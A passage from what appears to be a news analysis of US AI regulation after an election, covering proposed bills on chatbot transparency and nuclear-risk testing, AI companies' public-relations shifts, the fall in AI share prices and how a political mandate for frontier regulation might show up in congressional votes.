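Members backed by Public First don't all want the same law either. Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Her bill is closer to frontier regulation, and it may also be easier to pass because it deals with only one danger.

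AI companies have changed how they present themselves more than what they build. OpenAI is planning a public relations campaign that would rename data centres "AI compute campuses", according to Axios, and Meta is assembling a bipartisan team to improve its relations with Democrats. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. These moves are sensible responses to a revolt against data centres and a change of majority. If the companies expected compulsory testing of their models, they would more likely be lobbying over the details of the tests.

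Investors seem to have read the result in a similar way. The day after the election, shares in CoreWeave and Iren, which run data centres, fell by about 9% and 11%, while Nvidia, which sells chips around the world, lost 1.5%. But prices were already falling before the election. One Goldman Sachs basket of AI shares dropped 15% in October, so the election explains only part of the decline.

Grossback and his co-authors would look for evidence of a mandate in how the new Congress votes. If members believe there is a mandate for frontier regulation, some Republicans who have opposed such rules should start voting for them, most likely those from states where their party has just lost. The shift would probably have to come by the summer of 2027, because in the earlier cases members returned to their usual voting within months.
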